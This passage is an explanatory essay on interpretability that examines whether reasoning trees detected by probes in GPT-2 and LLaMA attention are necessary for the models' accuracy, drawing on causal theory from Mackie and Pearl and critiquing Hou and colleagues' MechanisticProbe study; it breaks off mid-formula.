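# Whether the reasoning structure detected inside a language model is necessary for its accuracy

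## What a probe detects and what "necessary" can mean

A language model is a computer program that takes in a passage of text, computes a long series of intermediate numbers, and ends with a probability for each possible next piece of text. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such models work inside, have found patterns in some of these intermediate numbers that match the steps of a correct argument. The patterns tend to be clearer on questions that the model answers correctly. The model may answer correctly because of the pattern and be unable to do so without it. But the pattern might also accompany accuracy without producing it, or produce it when something else would have worked as well.

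### From text to activations, and from activations to a probe

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has twelve layers, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA has 32. Each layer computes an update at every token position and adds it to the list there. The list at any depth is therefore the token's original numbers plus the updates from all the layers so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

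Attention heads and MLP blocks do the writing. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns a weight to every token up to that point (the weights sum to 1) and brings over a mix of information in those proportions. In "Zurich is located in", a head at the last token might put a weight of 0.7 on "Zurich", and its update would then consist mostly of information from that word. MLP blocks transform the numbers at one position at a time. All the numbers that arise while the model processes an input are its internal activations. They change with every input, whereas the model's parameters stay fixed after training.

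An input of 100 tokens gives LLaMA millions of these numbers in its attention weights alone (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*). Nobody can read that many by eye, so researchers train a second, much smaller program, called a probe, to look for one thing in them.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, describes a setup with two models. The original model maps an input to an output, such as a text to a sentiment label. The probe maps the original model's internal state at some layer to a property the experimenter wants to study, such as the part of speech of each word. The experimenter freezes the trained original model, runs it on many inputs, and records its internal states. The experimenter then labels each state with the correct value of the property, trains the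 probe on some of these pairs, and tests it on the rest.

A program much simpler than a language model can illustrate what the score means. The program finds the third smallest of the numbers 31, 8, 54, 19 and 42. For each number, it counts how many others in the list are smaller, which gives 2, 0, 4, 1 and 3, and it outputs 31, the number whose count is 2. If we train a probe on these counts to predict whether a number is among the three smallest, it only has to learn to output yes for counts below 3 to be right every time.

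A probe's raw score can be misleading. If the correct answer is yes in 60 per cent of cases, a probe that always predicts yes will score 60 per cent. A common remedy is to measure how much of the gap between a baseline and a perfect score the probe closes: (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline). With a baseline of 60 per cent, a probe that scores 80 per cent has closed half the gap. Belinkov cites studies in which probes recovered a good deal of information even from randomised models, which have learned nothing, so many experimenters use an untrained copy of the model as the baseline. A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the property may be absent or may be present in a form that the probe is too simple to detect.

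### Present, used, needed

Hou and colleagues trained their probe to recover a more ambitious property, the reasoning tree, from the model's attention weights. A reasoning tree is a diagram of the statements needed to reach the correct answer and the order in which they combine. If the task is to find the third smallest number, the leaves of the tree are the three smallest numbers and the root is the third of them. The model gives its answer as a single token, without writing out any working, so any steps must take place in its activations. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, calls this implicit reasoning, as opposed to explicit reasoning, in which a model puts its steps into words.

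Hou and colleagues found the tree in many cases, then asked, "is mechanistic reasoning necessary for LM performance or robustness?" By "mechanistic" they mean step by step, along the tree, inside the model; an answer is robust if it tends to stay the same when the input changes in irrelevant ways. They used correlation, which measures from −1 to 1 how closely two quantities rise and fall together, and found that accuracy tended to be higher where the probe recovered the order of the steps more clearly.

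Saying that information inside a model is necessary is a stronger claim than saying that the model uses it, which is in turn stronger than saying that it is present. The information is present if a probe can recover it. The model uses it if changing the information changes the output accordingly. The information is necessary if the model would no longer give the correct answers without it.

The counting program shows that information can be present without being used. The probe identified the three smallest numbers perfectly from the program's counts. But if someone overwrites the counts for the two smaller ones, 8 and 19, with a 9, the probe gets both numbers wrong and the program still outputs 31, because its last step only checks for a count of 2. Trained networks can also contain unused information. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which every training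 example had the same value for some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. A probe could still learn to predict it from the trained model's internal states. Barez and colleagues mention another source, leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

A model can also use information that it doesn't need. Suppose a model receives four statements: Anne is kind, kind people are green, Anne is tall, tall people are green. Asked whether Anne is green, it might combine the first two and answer yes. If something had blocked that route, the last two would have led to the same answer, so the answer did not depend on the first chain even though the model used it. Hou and colleagues kept this kind of duplication out of their questions by removing those with more than one annotated reasoning tree from ProofWriter, the collection of short logic problems they used.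 But the model may still reach a single conclusion by two internal paths.

To show more than that a structure is present, researchers have to intervene. Overwriting the counts for 8 and 19 was an ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of the internal state while the program runs and observing what changes. A probe can make the removal quite narrow. A simple probe for a yes-or-no property corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the experimenter can subtract the part of the activation that lies along that direction. If the activation is (3, 4) and the probe reads only the first coordinate, the subtraction leaves (0, 4).

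Activation patching replaces activations instead of removing them. The experimenter runs the model on one input, copies some of the activations, and inserts them into a run on another input. Suppose the first text describes Anne as kind and the second describes her as rude. If the copied activations push the second run towards the answer that fits a kind Anne, they carry information about her character that the model uses.

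If accuracy falls after an ablation, the removed part contributed to it, provided that the ablation did no other damage. If accuracy holds, Barez and colleagues warn, the model may still have been using the removed information, since a redundant copy or another path may have preserved the behaviour. An unchanged score is therefore evidence that the model didn't need the information, but it doesn't show whether the model used it. They also caution in their survey that attention weights correlate only weakly with causal importance, so recovering a tree from attention with a probe doesn't establish that the model follows that tree.

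### When decodable information counts as a representation

Philosophers also want more than decodability, because if correlation were enough, every internal state would represent countless things. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent a feature. First, the state carries information about the feature, so knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Second, the system can exploit that information. Third, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that small disturbances do not disrupt. Fourth, the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

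Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the streets and the ink the printer had in stock. A walker who navigates with the map uses only the information about the streets, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. If the walker used it only to mop up milk, it would not serve as a representation of anything.

A probe score alone provides evidence about only the first of these conditions, and testing the others requires interventions. Even a state that meets all four may not be necessary. Yetman chose the word "enables" because it is weak. The map enables the walker to find the way, as do the walker's glasses, but someone who knows the city by heart doesn't need the map.

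He also distinguishes using a representation from succeeding with it. A walker who always holds the map the wrong way round is using it, but reliably gets lost. Similarly, a reasoning tree could guide a language model's output even on questions the model gets wrong, so we need separate evidence that the model uses the structure and that the structure makes the model accurate.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, bases a related criterion on the notion of understanding. On this account, a system understands a property of a domain when it contains an internal model that captures real regularities and supports reliable prediction from them. Understanding comes in degrees, and a system that has only memorised its training data has none. Freeborn defends the account for neural networks in general and holds that language models need separate treatment. For the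 question of necessity, the account is mainly useful for showing that accuracy does not establish understanding in Freeborn's sense, because a memorising system can be perfectly accurate on questions it has seen.

### Four scopes of necessity

The claim "the model needs the structure" is incomplete until we specify what would fail without it. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, noticed the same gap in the question "What causes influenza?" This could mean what separates people who catch influenza from people who don't, or why some people exposed to the virus fall ill and others don't. Mackie calls the range of cases being compared the causal field, and the right answer depends on it. Four causal fields matter for a structure inside a model.

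| Scope | Claim | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| This one answer | Without the structure, the model would have got this question wrong | Ablate the structure, rerun the question and compare the answers |
| This trained model, on this kind of question | Without the structure, the model does no better than guessing | Ablate it across a large sample and compare with ablations of equal size elsewhere |
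| Any model trained in this way | Every accurate model that the same training produces depends on it | Repeat the training from many random starting points and ablate in each model |
| Any system that does the task | No method gets the answers right without it | A proof in favour, or a single working counterexample against |

Necessity at a wide scope implies necessity at narrower ones, apart from lucky guesses. If no system could do the task without the structure, no trained model could either. Evidence of necessity at a narrow scope is weaker evidence for necessity at a wider one. Suppose a second program finds the third smallest number by collecting the three smallest into a set and returning the largest member. Emptying the set makes this program fail on every list, so the set is necessary for this program. But the set is not necessary for the task, because the counting program gets the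 same answers without forming it, and no experiment on the second program alone could have revealed this.

The first two rows of the table can also lead to different conclusions. If ablation takes a model's accuracy from 90 per cent to 70, some answers depended on the structure and most did not, but the average can't be used to identify which ones did. The drop also has to be compared with chance. On true-or-false questions with both answers equally common, a model that has lost everything relevant still scores about 50 per cent, so a fall from 90 to 50 is a total loss even though more than half of the correct answers remain.

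### Causes that are neither necessary nor sufficient

A structure can matter a great deal without being necessary in any of the table's senses. It may also not be sufficient, where "sufficient" means that putting it in place is enough to produce the correct answer. In Mackie's best-known example, experts blame a house fire on a short circuit. They know that the short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. They also know that it was not sufficient, since there would have been no fire without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right spot. They mean that the short circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were enough for a fire, and that other sets would also have been enough. Mackie called such a part an INUS condition, an *i*nsufficient but *n*ecessary part of a condition which is itself *u*nnecessary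 but *s*ufficient.

He also gives a formula, in which *A* is an INUS condition of a result *P* if, for some *X* and some *Y*, "*AX* or *Y*" is necessary and sufficient for *P*, while neither *A* nor *X* is sufficient alone. For a language model, let *P* be a correct answer and *A* the detected structure. *X* is everything else on the route to *P* that uses *A*, such as the components that read the question and those that turn the result into an output token. *Y* is all the other routes, including recall of a memorised answer. The structure is necessary if *Y* is empty. Otherwise it is a contributory cause, and how much the model depends on it varies with how often another route is available.

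Mackie has a finer notion of necessity for single occasions, on which a condition is "necessary *post factum*" if it belongs to every sufficient set that was actually present. The reasoning structure passes this test when the model has only the reasoning route available for a question, whatever other models might do. It fails if a memorised answer is also available in the same run. Mackie's fire experts therefore have to find the short circuit and also establish that nothing else sufficient for the fire was present. Similarly, someone who says that a structure caused a correct answer has to establish that nothing else sufficient for that answer was present.

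According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021), regularity theories have largely been displaced since David Lewis criticised them in 1973 by theories that define causes by what would have happened otherwise. Mackie's later book, *The Cement of the Universe*, also leans toward this kind of definition. *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* gives the book's central idea, that a cause is necessary in the circumstances if the effect would not have occurred without it. The notes also list problem cases for this idea, two of which are common in interpretability. In the first, common cause, a third factor produces both the structure and the accuracy. In the second, overdetermination, two routes are each enough to produce the accuracy, so removing either one alone changes nothing.

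Experimental papers tend to use the same vocabulary more loosely. In their survey, Barez and colleagues call a circuit (a set of connected components) necessary for a behaviour if ablating it degrades the behaviour, but the survey's appendix uses a much stricter standard, under which the behaviour must disappear.

In *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) are unusually explicit about what they mean by "necessary". They looked for features, which they treat as directions in a model's activations, that are active when the model solves problems in English or Spanish and missing when it fails on the same problems in languages with less training data, such as Thai or Korean. They call a set of features *sufficient* if activating it improves reasoning in the weaker language, *necessary* if suppressing it worsens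 reasoning in the stronger one, and *specific* if random or excluded features do not have the same effect. They warn that these terms "do not imply logical sufficiency or necessity in the counterfactual-cause sense". The claims are limited to one trained model, one way of intervening and the questions tested.

Their results show how much the warning matters. On 311 mathematics problems in English, Google's Gemma-2-9B scored 56.9 per cent. Suppressing the features chosen by comparison with Korean lowered the score to 50.2, and suppressing those chosen by comparison with Vietnamese and Thai lowered it to 52.1 and 54.0. Suppressing random features left it at about 55. The drop for the Thai set is nine problems, three or four more than for random features. The evidence that the selected features have a specific effect is also weak when features are activated. In Vietnamese, activating random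 features raised accuracy slightly more than activating the selected ones, to 52.3 per cent against 51.8. The suppressed features are necessary by the paper's definition, yet the model still solves at least half of the problems without them.

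## A worked case of reasoning trees read from attention

Hou and colleagues studied whether a language model solves reasoning problems by recalling something it memorised in training or by working through the steps. They presented the study at EMNLP, a natural language processing conference, in December 2023, and concluded that in many cases the model works through the steps. Their evidence consists of probing scores, a pruning experiment and a correlation. The pruning experiment and the correlation come from different models and tasks, which limits how far one can support the other.

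### Three tasks and two models

In the first task, which was artificial, GPT-2 received a list of 16 numbers and had to output the k-th smallest, for k from 1 to 8. (Beyond 8, the task is equivalent to finding the k-th largest, with k again from 1 to 8.) Hou and colleagues used only numbers that GPT-2 represents as a single token. For each k, they finetuned (further trained) a separate copy of the pretrained model on 980,000 random lists. The input was only the list, with no instruction, so the model had to learn the task from the finetuning.

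The second task came from ProofWriter, whose questions give facts and rules in plain English and ask whether a further statement is true or false. At depth 0, the statement follows from a single given statement, which the model only has to find. At depth 1, the model has to apply a rule to a fact. Hou and colleagues left out deeper questions, about 30 per cent of the data, because those can have several valid trees. For example, given "Erin is cold", "If someone is cold then they are rough" and "If someone is rough then they are white", a model could first conclude that Erin is rough, or first merge the two rules into "If someone is cold then they are white". Nobody knows in advance which order to look for.

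The third task used the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a collection of multiple-choice questions from school science exams. Other researchers had annotated reasoning trees for only about 1,000 of the questions, too few for finetuning.

Hou and colleagues tested LLaMA on both language tasks. In the few-shot setting, the prompt contained four solved examples before the question, and the model had no further training. In the finetuned setting, which they used only for ProofWriter, they trained LLaMA's attention parameters on the task. Few-shot accuracy depended heavily on the number of examples. On depth-0 questions, LLaMA scored 50 per cent (chance level) with no examples, 76 with two, 82 with four and 54 with eight. Hou and colleagues used four examples because that number worked best.

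### From attention weights to two scores

GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so a list of 16 tokens produces 12 × 12 × 16 × 16 = 36,864 attention weights. Hou and colleagues kept only the 2,304 weights from the last token, where the model predicts its answer. They then averaged over the 12 heads in each layer, which left 192 values, or 12 for each number in the list. These 12 values are the number's attention profile, which shows how strongly the last token attended to that number in each layer.

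LLaMA required further steps because a statement or question in English has many tokens. For each layer, the formula averages attention over the tokens of a statement and then takes the maximum over the tokens of the question. Hou and colleagues also discarded layers whose attention contributed little to accuracy. In the few-shot setting, removing the attention in 13 of the 32 layers for ProofWriter, and in 15 for ARC, lowered accuracy by about 2 per cent. Each ProofWriter statement therefore has a profile of 19 values, one for each remaining layer.

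An appendix to the paper proves that tracing attention back through all the layers to the original tokens fails in deep models. Every token can attend to the first token, but none can attend to tokens after itself, so the first token's share of the traced attention builds up. If each token gives the first token at least a fraction ε of its attention in every layer, the first token's share after L layers is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^L. With ε at 5 per cent and 32 layers, that is 81 per cent. The proof treats attention as the model's only operation, and it explains why the paper examines each layer's weights separately rather than tracing attention across them.

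The probe is a nearest-neighbour classifier. It classifies a statement by a vote among the labelled statements with the most similar attention profiles. The team's released code, *MechanisticProbe* (2023), uses eight neighbours and gives closer ones more weight. The classifier has no parameters to train, and Hou and colleagues chose it so that the probe would not learn to solve the reasoning task itself.

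They split the recovery of the tree into two classification tasks. With G for the tree, V for the set of statements in it and A for the simplified attention, the split is

P(G | A) = P(V | A) · P(G | V, A).

The first classifier predicts whether each statement belongs to the tree. For the statements that do, the second predicts height, which is a statement's place in the order of steps. On the number task, the first classifier has to find the k smallest numbers, and the second has to identify the k-th smallest among them. On ProofWriter at depth 1, the second only has to distinguish the fact from the rule.

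Each classifier gets a macro-F1 score. F1 combines two rates for a class: how many of the items that the classifier assigned to it belong there, and how many of the items that belong there it found. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The two probing scores apply the baseline correction from the previous section, with A_rand for the attention of an untrained copy of the model:

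S_P1 = (F1(V | A) − F1(V | A_rand)) / (1 − F1(V | A_rand))

S_P2 = (F1(G | V, A) − F1(G | V, A_rand)) / (1 − F1(G | V, A_rand))

For the second smallest number, for example, the first classifier scored 96.77 per cent on finetuned GPT-2 and 48.60 per cent on the untrained copy. Dividing the difference of 48.17 points by the 51.40 points between the untrained score and 100 per cent gives an S_P1 of about 94 per cent.

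The comparison with the untrained LLaMA is less even than the formulas suggest. *MechanisticProbe* averages attention over the question's tokens for the untrained model but takes the maximum for the few-shot model. The untrained model also keeps all 32 layers and gets no solved examples. Some of the difference between the two may therefore come from the processing. The released code may not match exactly what the team ran, and at least one number in it differs from the paper, but it is the fullest record of the procedure.

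### What the probe recovered

On the number task the tree came out clearly after finetuning and hardly at all before. All figures are percentages.

| k | Accuracy, finetuned | S_P1, pretrained | S_P1, finetuned | S_P2, pretrained | S_P2, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6 | 7.1 | 92.9 | – | – |
| 2 | 99.4 | 5.9 | 93.7 | 20.7 | 98.1 |
| 3 | 98.2 | 13.5 | 91.6 | 13.6 | 95.8 |
| 4 | 94.9 | 20.7 | 88.3 | 8.0 | 92.5 |
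| 5 | 93.4 | 24.2 | 87.5 | 13.8 | 88.2 |
| 6 | 92.6 | 24.8 | 86.9 | 11.2 | 95.1 |
| 7 | 91.4 | 25.9 | 76.6 | below 1 | 91.6 |
| 8 | 91.3 | 22.3 | 78.7 | 1.1 | 93.9 |

The 13.8 for pretrained GPT-2 at k = 5 probably has a misplaced decimal point, since the raw scores in the appendix give about 1.4. Pretrained GPT-2 never answered correctly, which is unsurprising because its input was a list of numbers with no indication of the task. Comparing the two versions shows that finetuning produced the pattern and the accuracy together, but not which of them depends on the other.

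Hou and colleagues also plotted the average attention in each layer, with the numbers sorted by size. The lower layers attended to the k smallest numbers and the upper layers to the k-th smallest. When they gave the probe only the first layers and then added the others one at a time, S_P1 rose almost at once, while S_P2 stayed low until layer 10 of 12. This matches the order of steps in the tree, where the k smallest numbers are found first and the k-th smallest is then picked from them. In few-shot LLaMA, S_P1 levelled off at layer 2 and S_P2 only in the middle layers.

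To test whether the result depended on the finetuning method, they finetuned other copies of GPT-2 for k = 2, updating only some of the parameters in each. Training only the attention parameters gave 99.3 per cent accuracy, and training only the MLP blocks gave 94.1 per cent. Both produced probing scores close to those of the fully finetuned model. Training only the biases, the constants that the layers add, gave 76.8 per cent accuracy and a somewhat different pattern. They suspect that this copy had not learned the task well.

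LLaMA's results are less uniform.

| Questions | Accuracy, few-shot | Accuracy, finetuned | S_P1, few-shot | S_P1, finetuned | S_P2, few-shot | S_P2, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, depth 0 | 81.7 | 100 | 57.2 | 49.1 | – | – |
| Depth 1, 2 statements | 94.8 | 100 | – | – | 100 | 100 |
| Depth 1, 4 statements | 95.1 | 100 | 44.8 | 48.1 | 93.3 | 96.2 |
| Depth 1, 8 statements | 92.2 | 100 | 27.4 | 40.1 | 83.8 | 96.4 |
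| Depth 1, 12 statements | 90.5 | 100 | 26.2 | 32.7 | 77.6 | 93.5 |
| Depth 1, 16 statements | 89.6 | 100 | 17.2 | 21.1 | 77.9 | 89.3 |
| Depth 1, 20 statements | 88.4 | 100 | 11.1 | 15.8 | 80.0 | 94.1 |
| Depth 1, 24 statements | 86.1 | 100 | 9.4 | 17.3 | 80.3 | 94.4 |
| ARC, depth 1 | 56.3 | – | 97.5 | – | 61.7 | – |
| ARC, depth 2 | 55.4 | – | 96.5 | – | 53.4 | – |

Hou and colleagues write that finetuned LLaMA always has higher probing scores than LLaMA without finetuning, and infer that finetuning makes the model follow the reasoning tree more clearly. The finetuned model does score higher at depth 1 with four or more statements, but at depth 0 its S_P1 is lower, even though its accuracy is 18 points higher.

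The perfect S_P2 with two statements is uninformative because the untrained model's raw score is also 100 per cent, which makes the formula divide zero by zero. In the released code, the probed prompt lists all the facts before all the rules, so the fact always comes first in a two-statement question and a classifier could separate the two by position. The appendix also reports 78.3 per cent accuracy for few-shot LLaMA at depth 1, whereas every depth-1 sample in the main results has an accuracy of at least 86 per cent, and this gap is unexplained.

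### The correlation with accuracy and robustness

Hou and colleagues concluded that the models do reason along the tree, then asked whether the models need to. They used few-shot LLaMA on ProofWriter, because finetuned GPT-2 made too few mistakes to compare and LLaMA did poorly on ARC. They drew a random sample of 64 to 128 questions and computed LLaMA's accuracy, S_P1 and S_P2 for the whole sample. They repeated this 2,048 times (1,024 in the released code) and correlated the results.

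Accuracy correlated more closely with S_P2 (0.71), which measures how well the probe identified the order of the steps, than with S_P1 (0.27), which measures how well it separated useful statements from useless ones. The two scores were almost uncorrelated with each other. Hou and colleagues took the higher correlation to mean that the model is more likely to be correct when the probe detects the reasoning steps.

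Each data point is a sample of questions, so the correlation is not direct evidence about single questions. In the *MechanisticProbe* code, each sample mixes questions with few statements and questions with many. The code also obtains the answers and the attention weights from separate runs. It draws four new solved examples for each run, and the statements can come in a different order, so the probe does not read the attention that produced the answer scored for accuracy. The uneven baseline does not affect the correlation, because the code computes it once and applies it to every sample, and rescaling all the scores in the same way leaves a correlation unchanged.

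To test robustness, they altered one useless statement in each question by changing a statement S to "That S is false", which should not affect the answer. They sorted the samples into eight groups by S_P2. After the change, accuracy fell by around 10 per cent in samples with an S_P2 below 0.7 and rose by around 4 per cent in samples with a high S_P2. They describe the rise as the model being more confident in its correct prediction. But accuracy doesn't measure confidence, and the rise means that irrelevant changes altered some of the answers in the high-S_P2 samples too.

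The released script for this test appears to contain an error. It is supposed to pick a statement at random and skip any that the proof needs. But the check compares the full text of a statement with a proof that contains only labels, so it never finds a match, and the script negates the first statement every time. Sometimes the answer depends on that statement, and in questions with only two statements it always does, because both are needed. If the published figures came from this script, part of the drop in accuracy could be due to LLaMA responding correctly to a changed premise.

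### Where the scores and the accuracy come apart

Several of the study's results don't fit the simple reading of the correlation, which is that a clear tree goes with a correct answer and an unclear one with a mistake.

Finetuned LLaMA answers every ProofWriter question in the test correctly, while its S_P1 ranges from 49 per cent down to 16. If S_P1 measures something the model needs, the model needs very little of it. But the score may also be low because the probe misses information the model uses. At depth 1, the answer depends on one fact and one rule among as many as 24 statements. A model that is always right must be finding them somewhere, unless some regularity in the dataset reveals the answers. It could do so in a single attention head, whose signal is lost in the average over all the heads. Hou and colleagues list this averaging among the limitations of their study. S_P2 stays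 at 89 per cent or above in the finetuned model, so these doubts apply only to S_P1.

On ARC, by contrast, LLaMA's attention separates useful from useless statements almost perfectly, with an S_P1 of about 97 per cent, but the model gets only 56 per cent of the answers right. Finding the useful statements is evidently not enough. S_P2 is lower on ARC than on ProofWriter, which is consistent with LLaMA failing at the second step, but ARC's science questions also require knowledge that ProofWriter questions don't.

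The most interesting case is in an appendix, where Hou and colleagues made the number task harder. They extended the lists from 16 numbers to 64 and let k run up to 32. Accuracy fell smoothly from nearly 100 per cent to around 15. S_P1 stayed above 30 per cent throughout, but S_P2 dropped to 0 at around k = 20. They concluded that the model takes the two steps in sequence and that the second fails first when the task exceeds its capacity. (Larger versions of GPT-2 coped better with high values of k, and so did the same model when the numbers came from a smaller range.)

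If the second step had failed completely, accuracy should have been much lower. A model that picked at random from the list of 64 numbers would be right 1.6 per cent of the time, and one that found the 20 smallest and picked at random from those would be right 5 per cent of the time. GPT-2's accuracy stays well above both, so the model has some information about which number is the k-th smallest that S_P2 does not capture.

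The model may use rough knowledge of size. The numbers all come from the same range, so the 32nd smallest of 64 will usually lie near the middle of that range. Without sorting or counting, a model could always output the largest number below the midpoint. It would be right whenever exactly 32 of the numbers are below the midpoint, which happens about 10 per cent of the time. The probe is badly suited to detecting this kind of partial information. At k = 20, only one useful number in 20 is the answer. If an attention profile raises a number's chance of being the answer from 5 per cent to 15, most of the profile's neighbours will still be wrong numbers and will outvote the right ones. A score of 0 is therefore compatible with either a second step that works some of the time or a method with no second step.

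### Pruning the attention heads

Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the information about the tree "might be accidentally encoded but not actually used". To test this, they removed attention heads from finetuned GPT-2 and measured its accuracy on lists of 16 numbers.

They ranked the heads by the entropy of their attention, which measures how evenly it is spread. For each head they averaged the attention over many lists, once by the size rank of the numbers and once by their position in the list. A head that always attends to the smallest number has a size entropy of zero. Its position entropy is high, because the smallest number can be anywhere in a random list. Most of the 144 heads had either low size entropy, meaning they respond to size, or low position entropy, meaning they respond to position.

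Removing the 10 per cent of heads with the lowest size entropy, about 14 heads, caused a large drop in accuracy. Removing the 40 per cent with the lowest position entropy made little difference, and for k = 1 the model remained highly accurate even without 90 per cent of the heads on that ranking. This is a useful comparison, because it rules out the explanation that GPT-2 breaks down whenever it loses a few heads. (The published figure also has a line for removing heads at random, which the text doesn't discuss.)

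The argument connecting this to the tree has a gap. The tree depends on the size of the numbers and not on their position, so Hou and colleagues argue that removing the size heads would change the probing scores. Since removing those heads also changes accuracy, they conclude that there is "a causal relationship between our probing scores and LM performance". But they report no probing scores for the pruned models, and the pruning script in *MechanisticProbe* measures only accuracy. S_P1 and S_P2 may well have fallen, but one more run of the probe would have shown whether they did, and whether they fell as accuracy fell.

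The heads were selected by entropy, not by the probe. The paper's introduction describes them as "identified by MechanisticProbe", but the probe reads an average over all the heads and can't single any of them out. Selecting by entropy finds heads that are sensitive to size, which any method of finding the k-th smallest number needs. The counting program from the previous section never uses the set of the k smallest numbers, yet it would fail just as badly if it could no longer compare sizes. So the pruning result is good evidence that GPT-2 needs size-sensitive attention for this task, but weak evidence that it needs the two-step tree.

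The pruning experiment is also weak evidence about the correlation. The question of necessity arose for LLaMA on ProofWriter, but Hou and colleagues pruned a different model, a twelve-layer network trained on a single task. The only similar experiment they reported with LLaMA removed attention in layers that the model could do without.

### Whether attention explains a prediction

The method depends on what attention weights can reveal about a model, which researchers have disputed since 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights show why a model made a prediction, different weights should lead to a different prediction. For texts such as a negative film review, they constructed weights that emphasized entirely different words and got effectively the same output. Randomly shuffling the weights also often changed the output very little.

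The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) covers the responses. Serrano and Smith found that the words with the highest weights generally influenced the output more than those with the lowest, but that they often had to remove many words before the model changed its decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter, replying to the sceptics, fixed all the weights at the same value and found that on some datasets the model did about as well as before. Attention was unnecessary for those tasks, so we can't learn much about its value as an explanation by altering it there. They also transferred the learned weights to a simpler network, which then did much better than it had on its own, so the weights must have captured something useful about the words. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reports their position as being that attention is *an* explanation, not *the*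 explanation, and finds no definitive theoretical support for either side of the debate.

This may only partly carry over to GPT-2 and LLaMA, because much of the early debate concerned recurrent networks with attention added on top. A recurrent network reads a text word by word and carries information forward as it goes, so it can pass information along even when its attention is scrambled. In GPT-2 and LLaMA, attention is the only way for information to get from one position to another, so the answer has to reach the last token through it. This makes it more plausible that the weights from the last token matter.

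The meaning of the weights is still uncertain because, after a few layers, the activations at the position of the number 42 may also contain information about the numbers before it. If the last token attends to that position in layer 10, it might be retrieving the 42, a comparison between 42 and 19, or something unrelated to either. The weight shows only how much the last token takes from that position. Two models with the same attention profile could therefore compute different things, and a model could follow the tree without its attention profile showing it.

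*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) gives a more recent example, from models that carry out intermediate steps as internal vectors instead of writing them down. On arithmetic problems, all the models tested gave a considerable share of their attention to these vectors when producing the answer. The paper presents this attention as epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without explaining it, so it does not show that the answer came from the vectors.

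No reply to Hou and colleagues or replication of their results seems to have been published, but later work has approached the same problem with other methods. Zhang, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits*, accept that models embed reasoning trees, but point out that people can complete the same task with different kinds of reasoning and that it is still unclear which kind a model uses. They traced the connected components that GPT-2 relies on and how the importance of each token changes along the way. GPT-2's task was to predict which of the names in a sentence should come next, so the results neither confirm nor contradict Hou and colleagues' findings on lists of numbers.

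*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann et al., 2024) examines a small model trained to find paths through a tree and explains what its parts compute. Some of its attention heads copy information from one level of the tree to the next level up. These heads sit in several consecutive layers, so the model can climb several levels before it outputs a token. The step-by-step structure therefore describes what the heads do, whereas a probe would have shown only a pattern that matches the steps. But the model was small and learned only path finding, and the same analysis is much harder on a model like LLaMA, which has billions of parameters and was trained on many kinds of text.

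## What the correlation establishes and what it leaves open

Hou and colleagues asked whether LLaMA needs the reasoning tree, and their evidence was a correlation of 0.71 between its accuracy and S_P2. A model that never answers correctly without the tree could produce a correlation that large, but so could one that often does. Some invented results, with yes-or-no values instead of graded scores, show why.

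### Three sets of answers with one correlation

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and a probe detects the structure in 500 of them. The correct answers could be split between those 500 and the other 500 in any of these ways.

| Set | Correct, structure detected | Correct, structure not detected | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 425 of 500 | 75 of 500 | 0.70 |
| Never without | 329 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 0.70 |
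| Always with | 500 of 500 | 171 of 500 | 0.70 |

For two yes-or-no quantities, the correlation depends on four counts. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of correct and wrong answers where the probe detects the structure, and *c* and *d* the numbers of correct and wrong answers where it doesn't. Then

r = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)].

For the balanced set, this is (425 × 425 − 75 × 75) / 250,000, or 0.70.

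In the never-without set, the model answered no questions correctly when the probe found no structure, as we would expect if the model needed the structure. In the always-with set, the model answered 171 questions correctly with no detected structure, so it seems to have another way to reach the answer. But it made no mistakes when the structure was present, as we would expect if the structure were sufficient for a correct answer.

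These two sets have the same correlation because exchanging *a* with *d* and *b* with *c* turns one set into the other and doesn't change the formula's result. A correlation therefore mixes evidence of necessity with evidence of sufficiency, and we can't separate them without the four counts.

### The probability of necessity

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causal inference, defined a quantity that does separate them. The probability of necessity (PN) is the share of cases with the structure and a correct answer that would have been wrong without the structure. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that dates from 2000, write it as

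PN = P(Y_x′ = false | X = true, Y = true).

Here X is true if the structure is present, and Y is true if the answer is correct. Y_x′ is the value Y would have had if X had been false. Epidemiologists use the probability of necessity (PN) for the probability that a sick person who was exposed to something would have stayed healthy without the exposure. The strict standard in Barez and colleagues' appendix, under which a behaviour must disappear after the ablation, corresponds to a PN of 1.

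Nobody can observe Y_x′ in a case where the structure was present, so Tian and Pearl work out how high and how low PN could be. Their simplest result assumes no confounding, which means that the cases without the structure show how the other cases would have turned out without it. Write P(y|x) for accuracy with the structure, P(y|x′) for accuracy without it, and P(y′|x′) for the error rate without it. Then

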